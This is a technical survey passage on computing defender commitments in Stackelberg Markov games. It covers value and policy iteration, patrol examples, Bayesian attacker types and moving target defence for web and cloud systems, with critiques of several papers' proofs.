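In a Markov decision process, the weights β(s) don't affect which policy is optimal as long as they are all positive, because one policy is best from every state. In a Markov game, they can change which policy the program returns. Bucarey and colleagues showed this with the game from the third section in which a promise of good treatment can lure the attacker from an entry state into a final one. They fixed the attacker's discount factor at 0.5 and varied the weights.

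| Defender's discount factor | Weights (entry : final) | Defender's total from the entry state | Defender's total from the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 : 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 : 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 100 : 1 | 0.71 | −2.29 |
| 1/8 | 1 : 100 | 0.29 | 2.29 |
| 1/4 | either | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1/2 | either | 2 | 4 |

With a discount factor below 1/5, the program returned the policy that suits the more heavily weighted state. Equal weights gave the same result as weights of 1 : 100. At 1/8, the promise raises the defender's payoff by 0.43 if the game starts in the entry state and lowers it by 4.57 if the game starts in the final state, so the program returns the promise only when the entry state has more than about 10.7 times the weight of the final state. Above 1/5, where a stationary equilibrium exists, the program found it regardless of the weights.

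The weights should therefore be the actual probabilities that the game starts in each state. A defender who sets them all equal for convenience, as is common in single-agent planning, may get a policy suited to a starting state that never occurs.

### Larger games

The largest computations are for zero-sum patrols. In a 2014 conference paper on patrolling, Vorobeychik and colleagues dropped the yes-or-no variables for this case. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the program doesn't need to record which option the attacker takes. It minimizes the sum of the attacker's values V₂(s), and requires each value to be at least what the attacker gets from any immediate attack and from waiting. The program still contains products of probabilities and future values.

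On patrol routes that form a loop, the exact general-sum program took nearly 300 seconds for 9 targets, while the grid program took under 2 seconds. The grid program was close to its limit at about 50 targets, but the zero-sum program handled 1,000 in under 200 seconds. On loops with 4 to 9 targets, all three found patrols of about the same quality.

Patrols become harder to compute when attacks last several periods, because the boat's recent route matters. The paper handles this by treating the last few moves as the state. With 10 targets and attacks lasting three periods, remembering one move held the attacker to 0.52 and took 0.3 seconds to compute. Remembering two moves gave 0.48 in 7 seconds, and three gave 0.47 in 22 minutes.

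*Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) presents a method for deciding automatically where such memory is useful. Suppose a guard walks between two targets through a midpoint, each leg takes one unit of time and an attack takes four. If the guard's choice at the midpoint depends only on its location, its best strategy is to choose each target with equal probability. An attacker who strikes one target as the guard leaves the midpoint for the other then succeeds half the time. A guard who remembers which target it visited last can alternate between them and catch every attack.

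Kůr and colleagues' method starts with no memory and uses gradient descent to adjust the probabilities in small steps that reduce the damage from the worst attacks. Where the worst attacks call for opposite changes at the same location, it adds a memory value there and starts again. They tested it on more than 50 maps with up to 300 combinations of location and memory, using 200 runs of at most three minutes per setting. On random terrains with 33 locations, extra memory did not help. Their attacker does not discount the future and sees each move as the guard sets off, so the results do not apply directly to the boat game.

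*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) presents a solver that accepts general-sum games but plans for a fixed number of periods. It solved a six-state patrolling game over six periods in 4 seconds when restricted to state-only policies, compared with 66 seconds when policies could depend on history. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first six periods carry only about a quarter of the total weight of an endless game. The paper also reports that a mixed-integer program failed beyond one period on the same patrol, but that program lists every deterministic history-dependent policy, of which there are 5³¹ for two periods. Its failure is not evidence of the limits of the 2012 grid program, which is a different method.

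## Solving the game state by state

The mathematical programs of the previous section handle every state at once, so they slow down quickly as states are added. Value iteration instead repeatedly solves a small problem in each state. In a zero-sum game with equal discount factors, this finds the defender's best policy. The same steps can be applied to a general-sum game, but they may produce a poor policy or fail to converge.

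### The one-period operator

Bucarey and colleagues define the method precisely. It starts with guesses V₁(s) and V₂(s) for the discounted totals that the defender and the attacker expect from each state, usually zero. Each round then does the following in every state s:

1. Write down a one-shot game in which player i's payoff for the actions a and b is rᵢ(s, a, b) + γᵢ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · Vᵢ(s′). This is the immediate payoff plus the discounted guess about the future.
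2. Find the defender's best commitment in that game, with one linear program per attacker action and ties going to the defender.
3. Use the two players' payoffs from this solution as the new guesses for s.

The one-period operator is the rule that turns the old guesses into the new ones. Guesses that it leaves unchanged are a fixed point. The policies that solve the one-shot games at a fixed point form a fixed point equilibrium, and the totals they generate equal the guesses.

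Policy iteration uses the same one-shot games but updates the guesses differently. After each round, it solves one system of linear equations per player to find the total payoff each would get if they all followed their current policies forever, and uses those totals as the next guesses.

Kudo and Akimoto show that a fixed point solves a slightly different problem from the original one. The attacker's policy at a fixed point is a true best response to the defender's. However, the defender's policy is only the best one against an attacker who values future states at V₂ whatever the defender commits to. A real attacker who learned of a different commitment would recalculate those values.

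### When the method works

The recalculation doesn't matter if the attacker's reply never depends on V₂. Bucarey and colleagues prove that the method then converges to the stationary equilibrium, the single policy that is best from every starting state.

The argument compares two sets of guesses of the defender's values that differ by at most d in any state. For a given defender mixture and attacker reply, the payoffs differ by at most γ₁d, because the guesses enter only as a discounted average. The defender picks the best mixture and the attacker breaks ties between its best replies in the defender's favour, so the highest payoffs also differ by at most γ₁d. Each round therefore multiplies the gap by at most γ₁, and all starting guesses lead to the same limit. If the method stops when no value changes by more than ε, the resulting policy is within 2γ₁ε/(1 − γ₁) of the best one. With γ₁ =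 0.9 and ε = 0.0001, that is 0.0018.

The argument holds only if the attacker's best replies are the same under both sets of guesses. If a small change in V₂ makes the attacker switch actions, the defender's payoff can change sharply, and the gap may grow instead of shrinking.

The attacker's reply is guaranteed to be independent of V₂ in only two kinds of game, those with a myopic attacker (γ₂ = 0) and those in which the defender alone controls the transitions. In any other game, the attacker gives some weight to the future and, in some state, two of its actions lead to a state s′ with different probabilities. Raising V₂(s′) far enough makes the attacker prefer the action more likely to lead there, and lowering V₂(s′) far enough makes it prefer the other.

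The method can also succeed in other games. Zero-sum and team games have a fixed point because one player's values determine the other's. Bucarey and colleagues also give a general-sum game, with both discount factors at 0.9, in which the method converges to the stationary equilibrium even though none of these conditions holds. Games that never return to a state they have left always have a fixed point, which can be found by working backwards from the end, but it may be bad for the leader. In the enter-or-leave game of the first section, it gives the leader 0, while the best commitment gives 2.16.

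### Tolerate or expel

Solving state by state fails most clearly in a game from Bucarey and colleagues' paper that has an entry state and a final state. The previous section gave the best policies for this game. In the entry state, the defender either tolerates the attacker or expels it to the final state. If tolerated, the attacker chooses whether to stay or move to the final state. The defender's payoff is listed first.

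| Entry state | Attacker tries to stay | Attacker moves |
|---|---|---|
| Defender tolerates | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Defender expels | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

The attacker can never leave the final state. In each period there, the defender can either collect 2 while the attacker gets 0, or treat the attacker well, in which case the defender loses 2 and the attacker gets 1.

Let the defender's discount factor be 1/4 and the attacker's 1/2. Under the method, the defender collects in the final state, which is worth 2/(1 − 1/4) = 8/3 to the defender and 0 to the attacker. In the entry state, a tolerated attacker gets 1 now whether it stays or moves, so it stays if the current estimate of its value there, V₂, is positive. Each round then adds another period of toleration, so V₂ approaches 2 and the defender's value V₁ approaches 0. Expelling the attacker would give the defender −1 + 1/4 × 8/3 = −1/3, which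 is less than 0. At the fixed point, the defender tolerates the attacker forever and gets 0.

The stationary equilibrium gives the defender 2/3. The defender commits to expelling the attacker with probability 1/3 in every period. The attacker then expects 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 in each period it stays, which is no better than moving, so it moves. The defender expects 0 in the first period and gets 2 in every later one.

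Solving state by state rules out the same mixture. The one-shot game in the entry state assigns staying a value of 2, which assumes that the defender will tolerate the attacker in every later period. An attacker who believed this would accept a one-third risk of expulsion now. The threat works only because it also applies in later periods, and the method cannot account for this because it treats the future as given.

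Solving each state separately also rules out promising the follower good treatment in the final state. The promise helps the leader in the entry state, but in the final state's one-shot game it only lowers the leader's utility.

The outcome changes with the defender's patience, as long as the attacker is not myopic:

| Defender's discount factor | Stationary equilibrium | Fixed point equilibrium | Defender's total from the entry state |
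|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | None | Exists | At 1/8: 0.71 from the best stationary policy, 0 at the fixed point |
| Between 1/5 and 1/3 | Exists | Exists, but is different | At 1/4: 0.67 in the stationary equilibrium, 0 at the fixed point |
| Above 1/3 | Exists | None | At 1/2: 2 in the stationary equilibrium, while the method cycles |

When the defender's discount factor is above 1/3, the final state is valuable enough that the defender would rather expel the attacker than tolerate it forever. With both discount factors at 1/2, expelling is worth −1 + 1/2 × 4 = 1 to the defender. But once the method's estimates include an expulsion, the entry state's estimated value to the attacker falls to −2. A tolerated attacker would then leave on its own, so the defender prefers to tolerate it. Toleration raises the attacker's estimated value again, the attacker stays, and the defender goes back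 to preferring expulsion. Once the final state's values have settled, the estimates for the entry state (defender first) cycle through (3, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (1, −2). Stopping the calculation partway gives the defender a policy of either always tolerating, worth 0, or always expelling, worth 1, whereas the stationary equilibrium is worth 2.

The defender can achieve the value of 3, but only with a non-stationary policy. It can announce that it will tolerate the attacker for one period and then expel it with probability 1/3 in every period after that. The attacker gets 1 in the first period and expects 0 afterwards whether or not it moves, so it breaks the tie by moving at once. The defender gets 1 in the first period and 2 in every later period, for a total of 3. The attacker also gains, getting 1 instead of 0.

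The method may fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists and is the stationary equilibrium. In another of Bucarey and colleagues' games, the equilibrium is worth 0.27 to the defender from one state and 0.54 from the other. Value iteration starting from zero oscillates without reaching it, and policy iteration behaves similarly, but the mathematical program finds it. Failure to converge is therefore not evidence that a game has no stationary equilibrium.

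### Police patrols on a graph

Bucarey and colleagues tried the method on a larger problem, in which a police patrol and an attacker move around a network of locations. The state records both positions and whether an attack is under way, so the defender always sees where the attacker is. They have in mind events such as demonstrations and high-risk football matches, where police may know where a suspect is but cannot act until an attack begins. The model does not apply when the defender has to guess the attacker's position.

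In each period, the defender commits to probabilities for its next location. The attacker sees these probabilities, then chooses where to go and whether to attack. The defender fails to reach its chosen location a quarter of the time, while the attacker always reaches its own. An attack ends the game, and it fails if the defender is at the same location. If it fails, the defender gains 10 and the attacker loses 2 for each connection that location has. If it succeeds, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 2 per connection.

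The networks had 5, 10 or 15 locations, arranged as a ring, a path, a T or a complete network in which every location connects to every other. With 10 locations, the game has 202 states. The mathematical program ran out of memory at the sizes tested, while the state-by-state methods finished. Policy iteration was faster than value iteration on every network.

The table compares the quality of patrols from value iteration with those from a heuristic that solves each state's one-shot game and ignores the future. It gives the defender's payoff, averaged over all starting states, for networks with 10 locations, moves of up to two steps and a defender discount factor of 0.9.

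| Network | Myopic attacker: value iteration | Myopic attacker: heuristic | Patient attacker (0.9): value iteration | Patient attacker (0.9): heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.96 | 8.38 | −17.67 | 6.77 |
| Path | 9.07 | 6.69 | −14.10 | 4.94 |
| T | 10.62 | 8.13 | −12.96 | 6.14 |

Against a myopic attacker, value iteration finds the best policy, and planning ahead improves on the heuristic by 19% to 36%. Against a patient attacker, value iteration still converged on every network, but the policy it found led to heavy losses for the defender, so convergence was not a sign of a good policy. On the complete network, the two methods did about equally well, but the attacker's average payoff is listed as about 129,774, which is impossible because no single payoff exceeds 18.

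The heuristic's advantage against a patient attacker may be overstated. According to the paper, the heuristic was scored against the attacker's reply in the one-shot games, which is not a patient attacker's best response. That procedure should give the defender the same score against both attackers, but on the ring the score falls from 8.38 to 6.77. The large losses at the fixed point are more reliable, because the attacker's policy there is a best response.

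### When the follower sees the leader's action

The method is simpler if the follower sees the leader's action and not just its probabilities, and the leader doesn't randomize. The leader can then skip the linear programs, look up the follower's best reply to each action, and choose the action with the best result. Jeong and Lee (2026) study this version in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*. They store a value Qᵢ(s, a, b) for each player i, state s and pair of actions (a, b), and ask how quickly repeated updates approach a fixed point.

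With payoffs between −1 and 1 and a common discount factor γ, they show that the error after k rounds is at most

6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ).

Only the first term disappears as k grows. The number ε must be large enough to cover the leader's loss if the follower plays anything other than its best reply, and the follower's loss if the leader plays anything other than its chosen action, and these losses are seldom small in a conflict.

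Jeong and Lee prove that a suitable ε always exists, since 2/(1 − γ) is enough for any game. With γ = 0.8, that makes ε 10 and the bound's second term 150, although no two values in the game can differ by more than 10. The bound is informative only if ε is small. In their test game, ε has to be at least 0.5 at the solution, so the second term is at least 7.5, while the largest value in the game is 4.1. The actual error there shrank geometrically from five random starting points, but convergence was guaranteed because the game has only one state, so the players' actions cannot affect the future.

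The updates can cycle if nothing further restricts the game, and even when they converge, the limit may not be the best commitment. The centipede game, the running example in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, is a simple case. The players take turns, starting with the leader. On each turn, a player can either take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or continue.

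| Turn | Who moves | Leader's payoff if that player takes | Follower's payoff if that player takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leader | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Follower | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Leader | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Follower | 2 | 4 |

By backward induction, the follower takes on turn 4, so the leader takes on turn 3, so the follower takes on turn 2, so the leader takes immediately and gets 1. If the leader instead commits to continue on both of its turns, the follower waits until turn 4 and the leader gets 2. A leader who can randomize can get more by committing to take on turn 3 with probability 2/3. The follower then expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 from continuing on turn 2, the same as from taking, and the leader expects 2.67.

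### Policy iteration that never makes a state worse

Kudo and Akimoto's repair keeps the idea of improving the policy in rounds, but recalculates the attacker's full response to every new policy it considers:

1. Start with any stationary defender policy. Find the attacker's best response to it, and calculate the defender's total V(s) from every state.
2. For each candidate policy, find the attacker's best response to the whole candidate. Calculate what the defender gets from one period of play against that response, plus the discounted V of the next state. Call the result Q(s).
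3. Reject the candidate if Q(s) is lower than V(s) in any state.
4. Of the remaining candidates, adopt the one with the highest weighted sum of Q(s), and return to step 1. Stop when no candidate improves on V in any state.

The defender's true total under the new policy is never lower than V. Repeating the calculation in step 2 with Q in place of V, then with the result in place of Q, and so on, gives that total. The attacker's response stays the same because it is a response to the whole policy. The first calculation lowered no state's value, and a higher value for the next state never lowers the value of the current one, so the later calculations don't lower any values either.

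In the tolerate-or-expel game with a defender discount factor of 1/4, suppose the defender starts by always tolerating the attacker in the entry state and collecting in the final state. V is then 0 in the entry state and 8/3 in the final state. If the candidate policy expels the attacker with probability 1/3, the attacker's best response is to move. Q in the entry state is therefore 0 + 1/4 × 8/3 = 2/3. The algorithm accepts the candidate, which is the stationary equilibrium that value iteration did not find.

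The algorithm can get stuck if it starts from a different policy. Suppose the defender starts by tolerating the attacker in the entry state and treating it well in the final state. The attacker moves, and the defender's totals are 1/3 from the entry state and −8/3 from the final state. The stationary equilibrium gives higher totals from both states, 2/3 and 8/3. But step 2 still uses the old value of the final state, so the equilibrium policy's Q in the entry state is 0 + 1/4 × (−8/3) = −2/3. This is below 1/3, so the algorithm rejects the policy. Every other change fails the same test, and the algorithm stops at its starting policy.

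Kudo and Akimoto's guarantee allows for such cases. They prove that if another policy beats the algorithm's final policy in every state, that policy's smallest gain is at most γ₁ times its largest. In the example, the gains are 1/3 and 16/3, a ratio of 1/16, within the permitted 1/4. For a myopic defender, with γ₁ = 0, no policy can be better in every state, and they show that the algorithm reaches a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does better in one state without doing worse in another. The guarantee weakens as the defender becomes more patient.

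The paper leaves a rule for restarting the algorithm to future work. A defender can run the algorithm from several starting policies and keep the best result, or start from a policy found by another method, since the resulting policy is never worse than the starting one.

The search in step 2 takes the most computation because a change to the defender's policy in one state can alter the attacker's response in all the others. The algorithm therefore has to compare whole policies instead of optimizing each state separately. It also requires the defender to know the transition probabilities and be able to calculate the attacker's best response to any policy.

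### Planning over sets of attacker responses

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* gives a more thorough repair that also lets the leader use history. It considers a fixed number of periods and postpones the follower's choice until the leader's plan is complete.

1. After some number of periods, the leader's rules for those periods are fixed. For each way the follower could have played, record the probability of every history. This also determines each player's expected payoff so far.
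2. Collect these records in a set, called a credible set. It covers every follower policy, since no one yet knows which will turn out to be best.
3. Choose the leader's rule for the next period. Together with each possible follower rule, it turns the current set into the next one. The leader's choice determines the new set completely, with no element of chance.
4. At the end, find the record with the highest follower payoff, breaking ties in the leader's favour. The leader's payoff in that record is the value of the plan.

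The enter-or-leave game shows how this preserves threats and promises. After the first period, the set contains two records, one in which the follower left with 0.54 and one in which it entered. The leader then chooses the probability p of playing U. If p is 0.5, the record in which the follower left gives the follower the higher payoff, and the leader gets 0. If p is 0.4, both records give the follower the same payoff, and the leader gets 2.16. The leader can compare the two plans correctly because the option of leaving is still in the set when it chooses p.

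In effect, the leader faces a Markov decision process whose states are credible sets, and the paper proves that this process has the same optimal leader payoff as the original game. Value iteration therefore works again, with each set's value equal to the highest value among the sets that the leader can reach from it. However, there are infinitely many sets because the leader can choose any probabilities. When the leader's policy depends only on the state, the solver can discard a record if another gives the same probabilities for the current state and is at least as good for both players and better for one.

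The solver cannot examine every set, so it samples some and values each of the others using the nearest sampled set. The paper justifies this by stating that the leader's value is uniformly continuous, meaning that nearby sets always have similar values, but that cannot be true in general. In the two-by-two game of the first section, the sets for p = 0.5 and p = 0.501 are almost identical, but the leader gets 2.5 from one and about 0.5 from the other because the follower switches its reply.

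The paper's error bound relies on this continuity, so it has a weakness similar to that of the grid bound in the previous section. The bound would be loose in any case. For six periods, a discount factor of 0.9 and payoffs of at most 1, it allows an error of about 30σ, where σ is the greatest distance between any set and the nearest sampled one, while the leader's total over those periods is at most 4.7.

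The paper also reports tests of backward induction on the five small games mentioned in the third section. This method solves each state separately, from the last period to the first. The table lists the leader's payoff over six periods.

| Game | Credible sets, with history | Credible sets, state only | Backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1 |
| MATCH | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
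| Patrolling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cooperative games | 120 and 5.93 | 120 and 5.93 | 120 and 5.93 |

The gain in the centipede game comes entirely from planning for all states together. In MATCH, planning this way is not enough without memory. In theory, backward induction is already optimal in the cooperative games and the zero-sum patrol. The patrol is also a weak test because the attacker gains nothing under any method, even over a single period.

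The better plans can take much longer to compute. Over six periods, one of the cooperative games took 209 seconds to solve with history-dependent policies, 0.6 seconds with state-only policies, and 0.09 seconds with backward induction. MATCH was easier, taking about a minute for 15 periods with history-dependent policies.

Some of the reported payoffs are probably too high. In the eight-period centipede game, the solver reported 7 with history and 6.67 without it, although history cannot help there because each state can be reached in only one way. A likely cause is that the sample may leave out the follower's best response, in which case the solver evaluates the leader's plan against a weaker reply. The paper reports a similar overestimate in the patrolling game when the solver used more credible sets. A defender can check for this by calculating the attacker's best response to the finished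 policy, then the defender's own payoff against that response. For a state-only policy, this takes one run of ordinary value iteration.

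## Attackers of unknown type and defences learned by simulation

Every method described so far takes the attacker's payoffs as given. A company that runs a website seldom knows who will attack it, let alone how much each attacker values each target. Some models instead give the defender a list of possible attackers and a probability for each. In others, the defender starts with less information and learns what the attacker wants by watching how it responds.

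### One policy for several attackers

An attacker type is one possible set of attacker payoffs and abilities. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender knows the possible types and their probabilities, but must commit to one policy before finding out which type it faces.

For example, suppose the two-by-two game of the first section has a second type of follower, which gets 4 instead of 1 when the players choose U and L. This type plays R only if the leader plays U with probability at most 0.2. The leader can commit to 0.2 and get 2.2 against either type, or commit to 0.5 and get 2.5 against the original type and 0.5 against the new one. Committing to 0.5 is better only if the probability of the original type is above 0.85.

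The best commitment is also harder to compute. With one follower type, the leader solves one linear program for each possible reply, but with several types it needs one for every combination of the types' replies, and the problem is NP-hard.

Moving target defence is a natural application. Attackers usually study a system before attacking it, so the defender keeps changing the system's configuration, such as its programming language, database or network addresses, to make what they have learned out of date. Each change costs money and may interrupt the service, which limits how often the defender can make changes.

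Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, add attacker types to a Markov game to model this problem. Their main example is a web application:

- The states are four configurations, which combine Python or PHP with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database.
- In each state, the defender chooses the next configuration, which may be the current one.
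- The attacker is a "script kiddie" with 34 possible attacks, a database hacker with 269 or a mainstream hacker with 48. Each attack exploits a published vulnerability.
- The defender knows the probability of each type.
- An attack that works against the new configuration pays the attacker an impact score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard rating of how serious vulnerabilities are. The defender also pays a switching cost, which is higher between dissimilar configurations.

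Each attacker type knows the probability that the defender will pick each configuration in every state, but not which one the defender will pick next. The three types have about 439,000 combinations of replies in each state, but a mixed-integer program solves one state's game in less than a second.

### The learning algorithm

Sengupta and Kambhampati argue that security experts cannot realistically supply all the payoffs and transition probabilities in advance. Their algorithm, BSS-Q, is a form of Q-learning that learns the value of actions by trial and error in a simulator. The Q-value of a state and a pair of actions is the discounted total payoff a player expects when the players take those actions in that state.

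The algorithm keeps a table of the defender's Q-values against each type, and a table of each type's own Q-values. The defender starts by choosing every configuration with equal probability. Each episode then runs as follows:

1. Pick a starting state s.
2. Draw an attacker type, using the type probabilities for s.
3. Pick an action for each player. Both usually follow their current policies, but sometimes try a random action so that the algorithm keeps exploring.
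4. Send both actions to the simulator, which returns the defender's payoff, the attacker's payoff and the next state s′.
5. Update the defender's Q-value for this type and these actions. The new value is (1 − α) times the old one, plus α times the sum of the payoff and the discounted value of s′. The learning rate α controls how far one observation moves the estimate.
6. Update the attacker's Q-value in the same way.
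7. Treat the Q-values for s as the payoffs of a one-shot Bayesian Stackelberg game, and solve it. The solution gives the defender's new probabilities in s, every type's reply, and the new value of s for each player.
8. Move to s′ and return to step 2, until the episode ends.

Suppose the old Q-value is −2, the payoff is −5, the next state has a value of −3, the discount factor is 0.8 and α is 0.1. The new Q-value is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5 − 2.4) = −2.54. Step 7 covers every attacker type, not only the one that just acted, because a change in the defender's probabilities may lead the others to switch attacks.

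The defender plays both sides in this process and never meets a real attacker. Step 6 depends on the simulator returning the attacker's payoff. Sengupta and Kambhampati chose this design because Q-learning needs far more encounters than a defender could have with real intruders, and real intruders don't report their payoffs.

The algorithm therefore doesn't need a written-out list of payoffs and transition probabilities, but whoever builds the simulator still has to decide what each attacker wants. In the experiments, the impact scores serve as the attackers' payoffs. If a real intruder cares more about staying unnoticed than about impact, the algorithm learns the best defence against an attacker with different goals. The type probabilities are also an input. The paper suggests that a defender who meets real attackers should update these probabilities after each encounter.

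### Results on the web application

The experiments compared BSS-Q with two fixed policies and two other learning algorithms, using a discount factor of 0.8 and six trials.

| Method | How it chooses the next configuration | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policies | Equal probabilities, or the best single set of probabilities for all states | 84 seconds |
| B-EXP-Q | Favours configurations that have paid well, without predicting the attacker's reply | 225 seconds |
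| BSS-Q | Solves a Stackelberg game in each state | 151 seconds |
| B-Nash-Q | Solves for a Nash equilibrium in each state | More than an hour |

BSS-Q earned more than equal probabilities in all four states. In two of them it also beat B-EXP-Q and the best single set of probabilities, and came close to 0, the highest payoff in this game. In the other two states B-EXP-Q did about as well, and the best single set of probabilities never uses those configurations.

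B-EXP-Q did worst where it kept moving towards configurations that had worked well before, because each time the attackers switched to attacks that worked against that configuration. Even choosing configurations with equal probability did better there, since it gave the attackers no pattern to exploit.

In a further test, switches with a high switching cost could fail and leave the system unchanged. BSS-Q beat B-EXP-Q in three of the four states. These are small tests on one application, and they mostly show the value of predicting the attacker's reply. The best policy was not computed separately, so the experiments can't show whether BSS-Q found it.

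### Does the algorithm find the best commitment?

Sengupta and Kambhampati also offer a proof that BSS-Q converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the whole game. The proof relies on a lemma that policies form such an equilibrium if and only if, in every state, they form an equilibrium of the one-shot game whose payoffs are the Q-values. In the previous section's terms, the lemma equates stationary equilibria with fixed point equilibria.

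Two games from earlier sections show that the lemma fails in both directions. Both are special cases of the Bayesian model with one attacker type, and both fit the paper's assumption of a common discount factor:

- In the tolerate-or-expel game with both discount factors at 1/2, the stationary equilibrium is worth 2 to the defender from the entry state. In that state's one-shot game, built from the equilibrium's Q-values, always tolerating the attacker would pay 3, so the equilibrium of the whole game is not an equilibrium there.
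- In the enter-or-leave game, the policies that solve the one-shot game in every state are not the best commitment.

The proof assumes that a player who departs from the one-shot equilibrium in some state could gain by switching to it. This assumption leaves out how the attacker would respond in other states when the defender switches.

The convergence proof has a similar gap. To show that each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, it treats the attacker's value as if the defender chose its probabilities to maximize the attacker's payoff. In step 7 of the algorithm, the defender maximizes its own payoff, so a small change in the estimates can make the attacker's value jump. With both discount factors at 1/2, the update has no fixed point in the tolerate-or-expel game, so the algorithm has no correct answer to converge to.

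The convergence claim does hold for games in which attackers cannot influence the next state, such as the web application, where the next configuration depends only on the defender's choice, and on chance when switches can fail. In such games each type behaves like a myopic attacker, so Bucarey and colleagues' convergence argument for one attacker carries over to several. The algorithm still has to keep trying every combination of actions and gradually lower its learning rate.

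Even in these games, the defender should leave a margin for estimation error, because a small error in the Q-values can make some attacker type switch to a different attack, as rounding up did in the two-by-two game.

### Detecting intruders in a cloud network

Attackers who move through a system do influence the next state. *Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense* (Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018) describes a cloud network with a directory server, a web server and a file server. The attacker starts with ordinary access to the directory server and wants full control of the file server, which it can reach directly or through the web server. The state records how far the attacker has got. Running every intrusion detector all the time would slow the customers' machines, so the defender chooses which one to run in each state.

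The 2018 model is zero-sum. The table lists the attacker's payoffs in the state where it can attack either the web server or the file server.

| | No detector | Detector on web server | Detector on file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker does nothing | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attacker exploits web server | 7 | −5 | 10 |
| Attacker exploits file server | 10 | 10 | −7 |

The detectors lower the defender's payoff by 2 or 3 because they reduce performance. A zero-sum model has to count that loss as a gain for the attacker, although a real intruder gains nothing when other customers' machines slow down. If the two players meet only once with these payoffs, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to do nothing 73% of the time and benefit from the defender's precautions.

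Sengupta and colleagues therefore made the 2019 version general-sum and counted the loss of performance against the defender alone. They estimated this loss by flooding a simulated network with traffic, with and without each detector, and measuring the drop in bandwidth. They solved the game state by state and found that the defender should sometimes run no detector while the attacker is far from its goal, but should always run one when the attacker is close. They also tried the method on an emulated network from a cybersecurity competition, with five vulnerabilities and a limit of two detectors.

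A lemma in the 2019 work extends Korzhyk and colleagues' result from one-shot games. If, in each state, the defender may run any subset of a permitted set of detectors, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. This condition concerns each state separately, so the lemma applies most safely to the state-by-state solution. It is less reliable for a policy that deters the attacker with a threat in another state, since the defender may not want to carry out the threat.

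Sengupta and Kambhampati's second test of BSS-Q used the general-sum cloud game, with one attacker type and ten trials of 100 episodes. BSS-Q beat uniform random play and EXP-Q, the single-type version of B-EXP-Q, in at least one of the three states where the players have choices. In one state it also did slightly better than a learner based on Nash equilibria, which did not always find the best of several equilibria. The convergence argument for the web application doesn't apply to this game, because a successful attack changes the state. The game even resembles tolerate-or-expel, since the attacker either stays where it is or moves on permanently. The mathematical programs described earlier can solve a game this small, and comparing BSS-Q with their solution would have been a stronger test.

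### Choosing when to move

BSS-Q moves the system at fixed intervals. In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020), the defender also chooses how long each period lasts. The model is a semi-Markov decision process, a Markov decision process whose periods can differ in length.

When the system is in configuration i, the defender uses probabilities pᵢⱼ to pick the next configuration j and commits to keeping it for a time τᵢ. The attacker knows the policy and always learns the previous configuration, so it knows when the next move will come but not which configuration it now faces. Attack a needs a random time ξ to succeed against j, and then pays the attacker an amount R per unit of time until the period ends. A type picks the attack with the highest value of

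Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · E[max(0, τᵢ − ξ)] · R,

where E stands for the expected value, and both ξ and R depend on a and j.

Suppose that an attack works against the current configuration and takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one unit, as in the paper's experiments. The attacker then controls the system about 5% of the time if the defender moves every 0.1 units, 37% if the defender moves every unit, and 64% if the defender moves every 2.6 units. The defender minimizes its average cost per unit of time, which includes both these losses and the cost of moving.

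The defender cannot tell in real time whether an attacker has broken in, and relies on fixed type probabilities. It can still carry out its policy because the policy depends only on the system's configuration. This is an advantage over the threats in the fourth section, which work only if the defender detects what the attacker did.

Li and colleagues describe their attacker as myopic, but a patient attacker would behave in the same way, because here too the attacker cannot influence where the system goes next and learns the previous configuration whether or not its attack succeeds. The state-by-state method avoids the gap described above, and Li and colleagues prove that their version of value iteration comes as close as desired to the best policy. The proof assumes that the defender's cost changes continuously with the defender's probabilities, which is often false because the cost can jump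 when an attacker type switches attacks. The result probably still holds, because breaking ties in the defender's favour guarantees a best choice in each state.

The experiments used the same four configurations and three attacker types, with probabilities of 0.15 for the script kiddie, 0.35 for the database hacker and 0.5 for the mainstream hacker. They compared the proposed policy with equal probabilities and with a Bayesian Stackelberg policy that ignores the current configuration. The proposed policy had the lowest cost because it could avoid moves with high migration costs. With fixed periods and instant attacks, it settled permanently on PHP with PostgreSQL across a wide range of migration costs. The defender then accepts the losses because further moves would cost more.

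When the defender could also choose the period, from 0.1 to 2.6 units, all three policies used the longest one once migration costs had more than a modest weight. Beyond that point, the computed timing reflects only the imposed upper limit.

### Learning from real responses

All of these models require the attacker's payoffs to be specified in advance. A defender who repeatedly faces real attackers can instead try different commitments and observe how they respond.

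Suppose the leader in the original two-by-two game doesn't know the probability of U at which the follower switches from R to L. It can commit to a probability in the middle of the possible range, see which action the follower plays, and discard the half of the range that this action rules out. After ten trials, the leader knows the switching point to within 0.001 and can commit to a probability just below it.

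The search works because the leader mixtures that make a given follower action a best response form a region with straight edges. With more leader actions, these regions have more dimensions and more corners. In the worst case, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of leader actions, even against a single follower type.

Researchers measure what the leader loses while learning by its regret, the gap between the payoff it would have received by playing the best commitment in every round and the payoff it received. A useful algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to √T, playing 100 times as many rounds multiplies total regret by 10 and divides the average loss per round by 10.

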